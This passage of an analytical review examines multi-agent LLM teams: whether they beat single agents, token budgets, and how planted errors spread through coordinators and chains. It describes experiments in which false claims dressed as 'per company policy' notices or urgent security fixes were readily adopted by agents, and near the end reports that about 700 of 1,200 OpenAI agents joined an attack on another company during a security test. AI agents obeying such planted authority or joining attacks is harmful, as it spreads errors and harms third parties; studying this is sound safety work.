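The best evidence for the rule comes from Kim and colleagues' check of eight models on the two benchmarks they added later, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it was right in 15 of 16 cases. Those results are now also part of the regression, so the check is not fully independent. In nine of the cases, a single agent scored below 45%, and the best of the four kinds of team beat it every time. But picking the best of four favors teams, because any one of them might score well by chance. Each score came from only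 20 tasks, and in three of the nine cases the best team won by a single task. The average of the four kinds of team beat the single agent in six of those nine cases, and in none of the seven where the single agent scored 45% or higher. By this stricter test, the rule was right in 13 of 16 cases, and all three mistakes were predictions that a team would help.

Chance can also create the appearance of a threshold. If a single agent happens to do badly on 20 tasks, its score may slip below 45%, and the same bad luck makes the team look better by comparison. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out the size of this effect. Suppose that each additional point of a single agent's true ability changes the team's advantage by β points, and that a share λ of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences in ability. An analysis that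 plots the team's advantage against the single agent's measured score will then find a slope of

λ · β − (1 − λ).

Even when ability makes no difference to the team's advantage (β is 0), a λ of 0.9 makes the advantage appear to shrink by one point for every ten more points the single agent scores. Yang and Shi also simulated checks of the same size as Kim and colleagues' check. When they built in a real decline in the advantage, the rule got 74% of cases right on average and reached 15 out of 16 in only 4% of simulations. When there was no real decline, it still got 60% right.

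Results for three newer models fit the rule better. On the web-research benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in the best kind of team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three have the same rating for general ability, so a model's performance on the particular task seems to matter more than its general ability. The regression was less useful for choosing a team. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, but a different kind of team did best each time.

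If the rule is roughly right, teams of a given size will become less useful on existing tasks as models improve. Kim and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2025), who found this pattern when they compared teams with single agents. But developers give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again score below 45%.

### Agents that serve customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule in a setting that Kim and colleagues had not covered. Their agents worked for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, and had to change customers' bookings, orders or settings in line with a written policy. Another model played the customer. In the centralized team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third gave advice on the policy. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. Counting hidden reasoning, the team could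 write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation took.

Thirteen combinations of model and company passed the researchers' technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in twelve of them and about equally well in the other. The 45% rule correctly predicted ten of the twelve losses. In the other two, the single agent scored 33% and 34%, so the rule predicted that the team would do better, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. A rule that always favors a single agent would have predicted all twelve losses.

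Without any limit on tokens, the team matched the single agent in one of these two cases, but it wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. In the other case, it still lost by 10 points. The team clearly beat the single agent only when Yang and Shi had a different model play the airline's customers. The single agent, which used GPT-5 nano, then scored 37%, and the team scored 10 points more. Yang and Shi made many comparisons, so this could be chance, but it shows how much such results can depend on details of the setup.

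The team's design was also seriously flawed because the coordinator never saw the definitions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. As a result, the coordinator named a tool that did not exist in 13% of the changes it ordered, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed the coordinator the definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders unchanged, but they did not repeat the main experiment. About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the team they built, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

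The extra agents did not catch many mistakes either. Unwarranted changes to the database fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversations in which the agents failed to make a required change rose from 126 to 268.

### One agent with the team's budget

Many studies compare a team with one answer from one agent, which mixes the effect of communication with that of extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two by adding a third system that has the team's budget but no communication:

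team − one answer = (team − same budget without communication) + (same budget without communication − one answer).

*Debate or Vote* compared one agent with teams of five across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. One agent averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, averaged 74.7%. Voting on five answers gained about 7.6 points over one agent, and the debate then lost about 3.1 of them. The vote also took less computation than the debate, since it needed only the first round.

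Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern in a review of nine studies. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single answer and was also tested against a vote or another form of repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared against the sampled baseline. Across all baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower. Teams had a lower average score in all eight studies that used such baselines and a higher one in the ninth, which used a different kind. In a new experiment with one open model, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

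*PACE* also proves that if all agents start with the same material, their messages can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in that material. Messages can still help, because a model doesn't infer everything a text implies at once, but so can further reasoning by a single agent. Only an experiment can show whether messages or further reasoning make better use of the tokens.

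In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) ran such an experiment on questions that require combining several facts. They gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. According to the summary by Yang and Shi, the single agent came first or tied at every token budget except the smallest. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that passing information along can lose some of it but never add any. An agent that relies on another agent's summary therefore can't have more information about the sources than one that has read them. But this assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. If it overlooks facts in a long history, an agent with a short, well-chosen summary may do better.

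Yang and Shi cite tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) in which automatically designed teams also mostly did worse than a simple vote among five answers, at up to ten times the cost. The exception was a set of difficult mathematics questions.

Most of this evidence comes from questions that one agent could answer with the material it has. Teams should have an advantage when each member holds a different part of the evidence, because their messages then contain something new. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task called Hidden Profile, in which agents have to pool what they know to choose among four options. The debating agents did better than a group of separate samples that used less compute, but worse than agents whose messages did not match the question, and worse than random guessing. In that experiment, the agents evidently failed to make good use of each other's information.

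### When the budget grows with the team

A fixed budget is the right test for a developer who wants the most from a given amount of money. Someone who wants the best answer, or a fast one, may be willing to pay for more computation. Kim and colleagues also used a small budget. The single agents that Yang and Shi tested wrote an average of 3,500 to 61,000 tokens per conversation, depending on the model and the company.

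A large enough token budget removes the limit of three or four agents, but the number of tokens needed grows faster than the number of agents. By the turn-count formula, a team of ten needs about 32,000 reasoning tokens to have as many per turn as a team of three has with 4,800, which is 6.6 times the tokens for 3.3 times the agents. Agents that work independently avoid most of this overhead, since ten of them need about ten times as many tokens as one, plus those used to combine their results.

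Parallel search can make good use of a growing budget because most of the work requires no coordination. Anthropic's single agent, which failed to find the board members that a team of agents found, had a smaller token budget than the team. A larger budget might not have helped it much, because the history of a search through hundreds of companies may not fit in the model's context window. Comparisons based only on tokens also leave out the time a team saves.

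A coordinator that reads every worker's findings is also limited by how much text it can take in. If each worker sends 1,000 tokens, the messages from a hundred workers take up 100,000 tokens before the coordinator writes anything. Shorter messages make room for more workers but leave out details, and intermediate coordinators add another level of summaries.

A larger budget helps less with tasks where agents depend on each other at every step, such as the network problems that the 100-agent teams in *AgentsNet* failed to solve. Direct evidence on large teams is scarce because earlier team benchmarks covered at most two to five agents.

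Some researchers run hundreds of agents to simulate a population realistically rather than to complete a task. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) compares two such systems, both built on the model Qwen3-32B. When the first system grew from 100 agents to 500, its score for how realistically the simulation fluctuates rose from 81.8% to 82.0%. In the second, which preserves more of the differences between agents, the score rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. As the number of agents grew, a measure of their diversity fell by 9.9 points in the first system and 5.0 in the second.

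## Whether a coordinator stops an error or broadcasts it

A coordinator can catch the workers' mistakes, but its own mistakes can reach the whole team. The experiments described so far support both claims. The hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested lost the least when one agent was faulty, but that agent was a debater or a solver whose work another agent then judged. The star-shaped team that Yu and colleagues tested lost the most accuracy on facts, but its faulty agent was at the center. Both results could be right if the damage depends on where the error starts.

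### Following one false claim

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows single false claims through teams of agents. An agent has adopted a claim if it states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. For each round, an agent's probability of adoption, s, is the fraction of runs in which it has adopted the claim, and error coverage is the average of s over the team. The team has reached a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

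The model calculates each agent's probability in the next round from the current ones:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · sⱼ(t))].

The product Π runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that has already adopted the claim and drops it with probability δ per round, and the second covers an agent that hasn't adopted it. Each sender that has adopted the claim gives the reader a separate chance β of adopting it, and the product is the probability that the reader doesn't adopt it from any of them. With two such senders and a β of 0.5, the reader adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

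To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and recorded which outputs contained it over five rounds. Their "layered" team is a strictly one-way chain. In a variant, each of the four neighboring pairs had a 30% chance of getting a lateral link, which let the later agent reply to the earlier one.

| Pattern | Transmission per link (β) | Loss per round (δ) | Final coverage |
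|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Layered with lateral links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.82 |

A codeword has no meaning, so agents can't check it against a filing or other figures. An agent that repeated it only to ask what it meant would still count as having adopted it. The experiment therefore measures how readily agents copy text, which probably explains why they almost never lost the codeword once they had it. The coverage values also don't quite match the description of the experiment. Twenty runs with five agents can only give whole percentages, but the unrounded values for two of the patterns are 98.2% and 82.3%.

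### What the fitted model can predict

The fitted value of β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on the communication pattern, so it is not a property of the language model alone. A developer therefore can't measure it in a chain and use that value to calculate how an error would spread under a coordinator. Each curve was fitted to four data points with two adjustable numbers, so the close fit shows that the equation can describe these teams, but not that it can predict how an error would spread in a new one.

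β is 0.92 in the chain, where an agent reads at most one other, and 0.37 in the fully connected team, where each agent reads four. In the fully connected team, β would be 0.23 if every agent divided a fixed amount of attention equally among its messages, and 0.92 if extra messages didn't weaken each other at all. The fitted value of 0.37 is much closer to 0.23. This is some evidence for the version of Niu and colleagues' theory in which density adds little danger, although copying a codeword is a poor substitute for judging a claim.

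Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for early growth, β · ρ > δ, where ρ is the network's spectral radius. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0, so an error should not grow there under this condition. But the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain, roughly the share expected if it started with the first agent and each agent passed it on 96% of the time.

The condition fails here because, like the one by Niu and colleagues, it doesn't cover an error that travels the length of a chain once. The model predicts that the claim will eventually die out, but at the fitted loss of 0.5% per round, the first agent would take about 138 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped it. These teams ran for five rounds. A spectral radius of zero therefore doesn't protect a short one-way workflow.

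The result for lateral links is also hard to reconcile with the condition. A single reply link creates a loop and raises the spectral radius from 0 to 1, which should increase the risk, but measured coverage was ten points lower than in the plain chain. The replies may have distracted agents from the codeword. The variant may also have hardly differed from the chain, because each of the four draws had only a 30% chance of adding a reply link, which leaves a 24% chance that none were added.

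### The same error at the coordinator and at a worker

In a centralized team, a claim spreads fast once the coordinator adopts it, because every worker reads the coordinator's output in the next round. The table shows the fitted equation's predictions for a team of five in which one agent has the claim at the start with probability 1.

| Error starts with | Coverage after 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
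|---|---|---|---|---|
| the coordinator | 74% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| one worker | 33% | 65% | 86% | 99% |

In the model, a worker's error arrives a little later but spreads almost as widely. Xie and colleagues got a very different result when they planted an error in two existing frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, each with one coordinator and three workers. The error was an outdated notice about a change of data source, which they put into one agent's standing instructions.

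| Framework | Infection rate, error at the coordinator | Infection rate, error at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

The model does not capture this difference because it uses the same β in both directions. If a coordinator ignores most of what workers claim but the workers follow nearly all of its instructions, the model would need a separate β for each direction. The fitting procedure could not have revealed this problem because it gave all five agents the same starting probability, and so had no information about where the codeword entered.

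If all four agents made such errors equally often, the coordinator would be responsible for 77% of the spread in LangGraph and 68% in CrewAI. But the low rates for workers don't prove that the coordinator checked anything. A worker that adopted its own planted notice would make up 25% of a four-agent team, and both worker rates are below that. Either the rates leave out the worker with the notice, or that worker often failed to use it. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the coordinator calls on it, so some of the apparent filtering may be due to workers that were called late or never and had little chance to pass anything on.

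The 100% rates for the coordinator may also be higher than they would be for an ordinary mistake, because an agent has good reason to treat a notice in its standing instructions as an order from the developer. It might be more willing to give up a figure it had misread in a filing, especially if a worker objected.

This kind of spread also occurs in other team structures. Xie and colleagues ran the notice through six frameworks, including chains and group chats where every agent sees the whole conversation. In five of them, every agent ended up infected, and in the sixth, a chain, 89% did, even though the teams included agents assigned to review the work. The first agent in a chain is in much the same position as a coordinator, since every later agent builds on its output. An error by the last agent can't infect the others, but it goes straight into the final result.

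Systems labeled "centralized" also differ widely in how far they spread errors. In a separate test, disguised false claims introduced through messages reached nearly all of LangGraph's final results but only 42% of CrewAI's. The spread evidently depends on how a coordinator decides what to pass on, as well as on its links to other agents.

### When a coordinator is worth having

Suppose four workers each write one section of the financial report, and each section contains a mistake with probability w. The report is wrong if any section is. Without a coordinator, a program joins the sections, and the report is wrong with probability

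1 − (1 − w)⁴.

A coordinator now reads the sections and repairs a fraction d of the mistakes. It also ruins the report by itself with probability e, for example by giving everyone a false premise or "correcting" a figure that was right. If all errors are independent, the report is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − e) · (1 − w · (1 − d))⁴.

When w is 5%, a report produced without a coordinator is wrong 18.5% of the time. A coordinator that catches 60% of the mistakes and adds its own to 3% of reports lowers this to 10.5%. The table shows how often a coordinator can err before it stops being useful.

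| Share of workers' mistakes it catches (d) | Reports still wrong because of workers | Coordinator helps if its own error rate (e) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| 40% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| 60% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 3.9% | 15.2% |

When errors are rare, the limit in the last column is about 4 · w · d, and the remaining worker errors in the middle column are about 4 · w · (1 − d). A coordinator that catches 60% of mistakes and errs in 10% of reports is the team's largest single source of failure, but the team would do worse without it. A coordinator that catches only 20% does more harm than good well before its own errors outnumber the worker errors it misses.

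A coordinator is harder to justify when the workers are more accurate. If they err in only 1% of sections, a coordinator that detects 60% of errors has to keep its own error rate below 2.4%. Adding workers gives it more mistakes to catch but also more to read, which may lower its detection rate. If it runs on the same model as the workers, it is likely to miss many of their mistakes, since copies of a model share weaknesses.

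Workers can also correct the coordinator. If each of the four has a 20% chance of noticing a mistake by the coordinator, independently of the others, and the coordinator accepts the objection, 41% of its errors remain. At a detection rate of 60%, it could then make mistakes in up to 29% of reports and still improve the result. In practice, workers may not know enough to object. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that workers generally can't see the full task, so poor task division or a poor choice of specialist affects everything that follows.

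Adding a checker below the coordinator doesn't solve this. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system in which an evaluator compares each result with the subtask the coordinator assigned. If the coordinator asked for the wrong year's revenue, the evaluator would probably approve a correct answer to that request. The system's coordinator also divides up the work knowing only the names of the available agents and their actions, much like the coordinator in Yang and Shi's tests that had never seen the tool definitions.

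### What coordinators catch

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their runs into four types. Two of these are numerical drift, in which small errors build up until a calculation is more than 5% off, and omission, which is a failure to use information the team had already established.

| Type of error | Single-agent baseline | Independent | Centralized | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
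| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

The coordinator helped most with omissions, which makes sense because it sees all the sections and can notice when one ignores another. It helped much less with wrong numbers, which it could often find only by repeating a worker's calculation or going back to the source. It did slightly better than a fully connected team on contradictions and omissions, and no better on numerical drift, so much of the benefit seems to come from having any other agent read the work.

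Centralized teams had even less of an advantage in their final answers. They failed on 53.7% of tasks, about as often as single agents, compared with 52.3% for fully connected teams and 63.0% for independent teams. Centralized teams therefore gave about 15% fewer wrong answers than independent teams, a much smaller difference than the factors of 4.4 and 17.2 for the two might suggest.

### Strong coordinator or strong workers

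If a team's results depend entirely on its coordinator, developers should give that role to their best model. Kim and colleagues tested this on 100 web-research tasks by combining a strong and a weak model from the same company. The scores for the all-strong teams can be calculated from the differences they report.

| Strong and weak model | All strong | Strong coordinator, weak workers | Weak coordinator, strong workers |
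|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 | 43% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 18% | 23% |

Strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three pairs, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the workers' ability matters more. But the differences are only two to five tasks out of 100, and their sum, 12 points, is little more than one standard error if we treat the runs as independent. The GPT and Gemini results show more clearly that a weak model in either role lowers the score a lot. This is uncertain for the Claude models, because a chart in the same paper gives the all-strong team 32% instead of 43%, which would put it below both mixed teams.

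Ability can't be the whole explanation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinated GPT-5 workers, the team scored 17%, the lowest of any mixed centralized team, although both models are strong. Perhaps models from different companies misunderstand each other's instructions or reports. In fully connected teams, mixing strong and weak models did little harm. Two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano agent scored 56%, while three GPT-5 agents scored 50%. In a debate, other agents do the same work as the weak one, but a centralized team has only one coordinator and may give each part of the task to only one worker.

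*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen3 models of different sizes. A coordinator divided up questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools, among a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader. With 8 billion parameters in every agent, the team answered 12.7% correctly. This rose to 15.8% when the workers reasoned step by step before answering, and to 23.0% when only the coordinator did. With a reasoning coordinator, the team did as well with 1.7-billion-parameter workers as with 8-billion-parameter ones, and only 0.6 points better with 32-billion-parameter ones.

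This is good evidence that the coordinator's reasoning matters, but weak evidence that its size does. When all agents reasoned and the workers had 8 billion parameters, the team scored 24.8% with an 8-billion-parameter coordinator and 21.2% with one four times as large.

The two studies probably disagree because their workers had different jobs. In the tests by Żywot and colleagues, the coordinator made an average of 2.7 tool calls per question without step-by-step reasoning and 1.1 with it. The workers mattered less partly because the coordinator gave them less to do, and most of their remaining tasks were short, such as running a search or a piece of code. The workers in the web-research tests could take several steps of their own in each round, so they made more of the decisions about what to search for and what to believe.

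Two other papers show that either the coordinator or a worker can be the weak point. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), most of the models tested as coordinators could not keep a long series of assignments coherent, particularly models with short context windows or a poor grasp of instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80% on a measure of structural similarity but completed only 30% of the tasks, so a plan with nearly the right structure can still fail. In *SAGE*, the difficult role was the worker that writes the exact tool calls. Quantized models, which store their parameters with less precision to save memory, were unsuitable for that role but usable in others.

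None of these comparisons measures how well a coordinator contains errors, because a stronger model might raise the final score by planning better, catching more of the workers' mistakes or making fewer of its own.

### Varying only where the error starts

To settle the matter, researchers would have to keep the team and tasks the same and change only where an error enters. They could plant the false revenue figure in the coordinator's first assignment, in one worker's report, or in the coordinator's draft of the final text. Runs without a planted error would show how often the team fails anyway. The comparison of LangGraph and CrewAI by Xie and colleagues already varies the entry point, but a better test would put the error in an ordinary message instead of standing instructions, and make sure that the worker with the error reports to the coordinator.

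Researchers should record both coverage and whether the final report is correct. An error in the first assignment could spread to every worker and still be corrected at the end, while one in the final draft makes the report wrong without spreading to any other agent. Researchers would need about 200 runs per entry point to reliably distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one.

Repeating the test with the same agents in a fully connected team would show how the coordinator affects the spread of errors. In a third version, workers could see the full task and object to their assignments. If the coordinator's errors then did much less damage, the problem would be the limits on what workers can know and say, which developers could change without removing the coordinator.

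Researchers could also use the runs without a planted error to count how often each agent makes its own mistakes. Suppose a team has four workers, and a coordinator's error always reaches the final report while a worker's error does so one time in ten. The coordinator would then cause most of the failures if it made more than 0.4 times as many errors as a single worker.

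## Whether later agents correct or adopt the errors they receive

An agent's error reaches the final result only if the agents that receive it pass it on. This is simplest to study in chains, where an error has only one route to the end, but two of the most detailed comparisons contradict each other. Huang and colleagues found that when one agent was faulty, performance fell more in chains than in any other structure. Shen and colleagues found that one agent's error affected the final answer least in chains.

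### Why two studies of chains disagree

| | Huang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | programming, arithmetic, translation, comparing chatbot answers | multiple-choice questions |
| What later agents do | test or review the work they receive | answer the same question themselves |
| Faulty agent | the one that writes the solution | each of the six agents in turn |
| Measure of damage | points lost on the task | right answers that turned wrong, weighted by links |

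The prompt that Huang and colleagues give for MetaGPT's reviewer contains the original task as well as the earlier results. The agents in the other study also read the question along with their neighbors' answers. A lack of access to the task therefore does not explain the difference, at least for MetaGPT among the fragile chains.

The agents' roles in the task matter more. Each of Shen and colleagues' agents gives its own answer, so one that ignores the other agent still contributes an independent answer. MetaGPT's reviewer uses a checklist that includes whether all calculations are correct and whether the answer contains subtle errors. If it finds nothing wrong, it approves the work and stops, so any error it overlooks stays in the final result.

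The damage also depends on which agent is faulty. Self-collaboration, the other chain that Huang and colleagues tested, consists of an analyst, a coder and a tester, so a coder's error must get past only one agent. In a chain of six, the first agent's error must get past five. If each agent passes on half of the errors it receives and the last one gives the answer, the first agent's error reaches the answer 3% of the time and the fifth agent's 50%. The average over all six positions is 33%. A study that always corrupts the agent just before the tester will therefore find more damage than one that averages over positions.

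But an early error can do more harm than a later one. The programming score fell to 22.0 when Huang and colleagues rewrote the profile of MetaGPT's product manager, compared with 26.8 when they rewrote the engineer's. Later agents probably treated the product manager's faulty description as their assignment, and a tester can't find a mistake by checking a program against a specification that contains it.

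The results may also depend on the measure. Chains were among the most fragile arrangements in Shen and colleagues' other test, which measured accuracy instead of weighted flips.

Researchers disagree on which systems are chains. Huang and colleagues classify MetaGPT as linear. Xie and colleagues also call it a chain, but note that later agents read several earlier documents, not only the latest. Liu and colleagues class it as a shared message pool. MetaGPT, one of the two systems behind the finding that chains are fragile, is therefore not a chain in the strict sense.

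Huang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the agents' instructions explain much of the chain's fragility. Without changing the chain, they added a passage to the profiles of Self-collaboration's agents that allowed them to challenge the work they received. When software corrupted the coder's messages, this addition raised the programming score from 40.9 to 72.0, close to the 76.2 the team scored without a fault.

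Even the original chains corrected some errors. Huang and colleagues also altered the programs of a single GPT-3.5 agent that had no other agent to review them, and its score fell by 74%, from 58.4 to 15.2. The two chains, Self-collaboration and MetaGPT, each lost 46%. If the planted errors were equally harmful in all three cases, the other agents in the chains repaired about 37% of the damage. The two flat systems, whose agents could talk back and forth, lost 47% and 53%, so the chains did no worse than the flat systems in this condition.

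### Errors over several hand-offs

Suppose the first of five agents misreads the revenue of 480 million as 840. If each later agent passes the error on with probability a, it reaches the end of the chain with probability

a⁴.

If the error has a 0.92 chance of surviving each hand-off, the value Xie and colleagues fitted to their chain, it survives all four 72% of the time. If the chance is 0.5, it survives all four 6% of the time. The 0.92 comes from agents copying a codeword, and agents may be less likely to accept a wrong revenue figure.

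Xie and colleagues also fitted their model to runs in which they planted false claims disguised as official notices. The fitted transmission rate was 0.985 in LangChain and 0.593 in MetaGPT, both with four agents. At these rates, a claim would survive three hand-offs 96% of the time in LangChain and 21% of the time in MetaGPT. In the runs, the claim reached 96% of LangChain's final results and 94% of MetaGPT's. The model fitted MetaGPT badly, perhaps because MetaGPT's later agents can receive the same claim from several other agents.

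A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Assume that each message containing the claim persuades a reader with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If the first of four agents makes the claim and each later agent reads only the previous agent's message, the claim reaches the last agent 22% of the time. If each agent reads all earlier messages, the figure rises to 85%. Reading more documents gives an agent more chances to spot a contradiction, but not if all the documents rely on the same wrong figure.

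Later agents can also add mistakes of their own. If five agents do separate parts of a report, each part has a 5% chance of containing an error and nobody corrects anything, the report contains an error with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

If all five instead did the whole task, each with a 5% chance of error, and took a majority vote, the result would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, provided that their errors were independent. A real chain usually lies between these cases, since its agents build on earlier work but also correct some of it. Let x be the probability that the work is wrong when an agent receives it. The agent corrects wrong work with probability c and spoils correct work with probability e. The probability that the work is wrong when it leaves the agent is

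(1 − c) · x + e · (1 − x).

The table starts with correct input and sets e to 5%. A correction rate of 8% corresponds to the fitted transmission rate of 0.92, and a rate of 37% corresponds to the estimate for the two programming chains.

| Share of inherited errors each agent corrects | Wrong after 5 agents | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 8% | 19% | 29% | 36% |
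| 37% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Without correction, a longer chain keeps getting worse. With correction, the error rate levels off at e / (e + c), so a long chain need not be much worse than a short one. But an additional agent lowers the error rate only if it corrects more work than it spoils, which requires

c · x > e · (1 − x).

If 5% of the work an agent receives is wrong and the agent corrects half of those errors, it has to spoil less than 2.6% of the correct work to reduce the total number of errors. A reviewer that often makes correct work wrong can therefore do harm even if it catches many real errors.

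Xie and colleagues argue that errors also become harder to remove over time, because agents build more work on them. This is plausible, but their measurement doesn't show it. They counted the rounds in which agents had produced work containing the error before someone intervened. The count rose from 1.0 for an intervention at the second step to 3.9 at the sixth. It would rise with any delay, even if a late correction worked as well as an early one.

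### Errors that look right

Later agents correct errors more often when the errors are easier to recognize. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of the programming errors that their software planted. The largest group, with 23 errors, involved positions and ranges, such as a loop that runs one step too far. Another 20 were wrong calculations. These errors look like ordinary code, so a reviewer has to work out what the program should do before it can notice them.

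A reassuring comment can make agents more likely to accept an error. In one example, agents found an error in a function that tracks a bank balance. When the researchers added a comment saying that someone had corrected the bug, the agents accepted the same faulty code. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems they tested. An agent that reads "checked against the annual filing" next to the revenue of 840 might make the same mistake.

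Longer discussions didn't reliably help. In Camel, the two-agent system, conversations with planted errors lasted 8.9 rounds on average when the program eventually passed its tests and 11.6 when it didn't. The agents failed on the harder problems despite discussing them for longer.

How a sender presents a claim can matter more than the network that carries it. Xie and colleagues inserted false claims into six frameworks, presenting them in three ways. A plainly stated claim reached the final result in 12% of runs or fewer in almost every combination of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on a set of logic and calculation problems, at 47%. When the researchers added phrases such as "per company policy", the claim reached 85% to 100% of final results in every framework except CrewAI. Presenting it as an urgent security fix had a similar effect.

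Agents can therefore ignore or reject an unsupported false claim, but they tend to accept one that appears authoritative. An ordinary mistake falls between these cases. A misread revenue figure, for example, has no official endorsement, but it appears in another agent's finished work, and it may be consistent with the rest of the document because that agent used it to calculate the other figures.

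### Whether agents defer to one another

An agent may know the right answer and still give it up because a colleague disagrees. *Debate or Vote* presents a model in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged. That model would fit agents that only copy each other. If each agent copies a randomly chosen colleague's answer, right and wrong answers spread in proportion to how common they already are, so the expected share of right answers stays the same.

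Agents improve on random copying only if they are better at giving up wrong answers than right ones. In that paper's word-problem debates, 77.4% of answers were right at the start. To keep accuracy steady, an agent with a wrong answer would have to be 3.4 times as likely to switch to the right one as an agent with the right answer is to abandon it. Random copying would produce this ratio. Accuracy fell, so the agents did slightly worse on average than if they had copied each other at random.

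In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) claim that larger models resist bad arguments less well than small ones. They had four agents in turn assess each of 5,760 invented loan applications, in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written. According to the paper, small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%.

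The paper doesn't explain what counts as an error or a correction, so these alarming figures may not be well founded. It mentions risk labels from a fixed scoring function, but an appendix says the goal was not to establish a correct lending rule. A "correction" might be any reversal of an earlier decision by a later agent, whether or not the earlier decision was wrong.

The paper's own data on agent order also suggest the opposite. That comparison changed only the order and kept the applications and roles the same.

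| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 points |

Larger models were much less sensitive to order, although the paper says that the sensitivity persists or grows. A 21-point range is still large for a lender, and with 5,760 applications it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

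The claim of near-total agreement is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If later agents almost always repeat the first agent's decision, the final approval rate should be nearly the same as the first agent's own. The first agent has seen only the application, so the four roles' approval rates would have to differ by about 20 points when each role works alone. But Bajaj and colleagues write that those rates are much closer together.

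Agreement doesn't prove deference either. Four copies of a capable model may reach the same decision about an application because they all read it correctly, or because they share a bias. To distinguish these causes from deference, researchers need to know how often the same four roles agree when they can't see each other's decisions. Bajaj and colleagues had the roles decide separately and a judge combine the results, but they used this test to study approval rates. Separating the roles removed the effect of order, but with the small Llama model, the judge approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores.

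Huang and colleagues' results allow a better comparison of model strength because GPT-3.5 produced the altered messages for both the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o teams. The table shows what share of its undisturbed score each kind of team lost.

| Structure | GPT-3.5 agents | GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 31% | 34% |
| Flat | 26% | 10% |
| Hierarchical | 9% | 6% |

The stronger model handled errors much better than the weaker one in flat teams, slightly better in hierarchical teams, and no better in chains. This suggests that a more capable agent corrects more errors when its position lets it question another agent or compare answers. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two and the models Bajaj and colleagues tested are much less capable than those of 2026.

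In the largest reported case of agents influencing each other, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a security test and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. There was no comparison group to show how many would have joined without the messages.

### What goes wrong in each pattern

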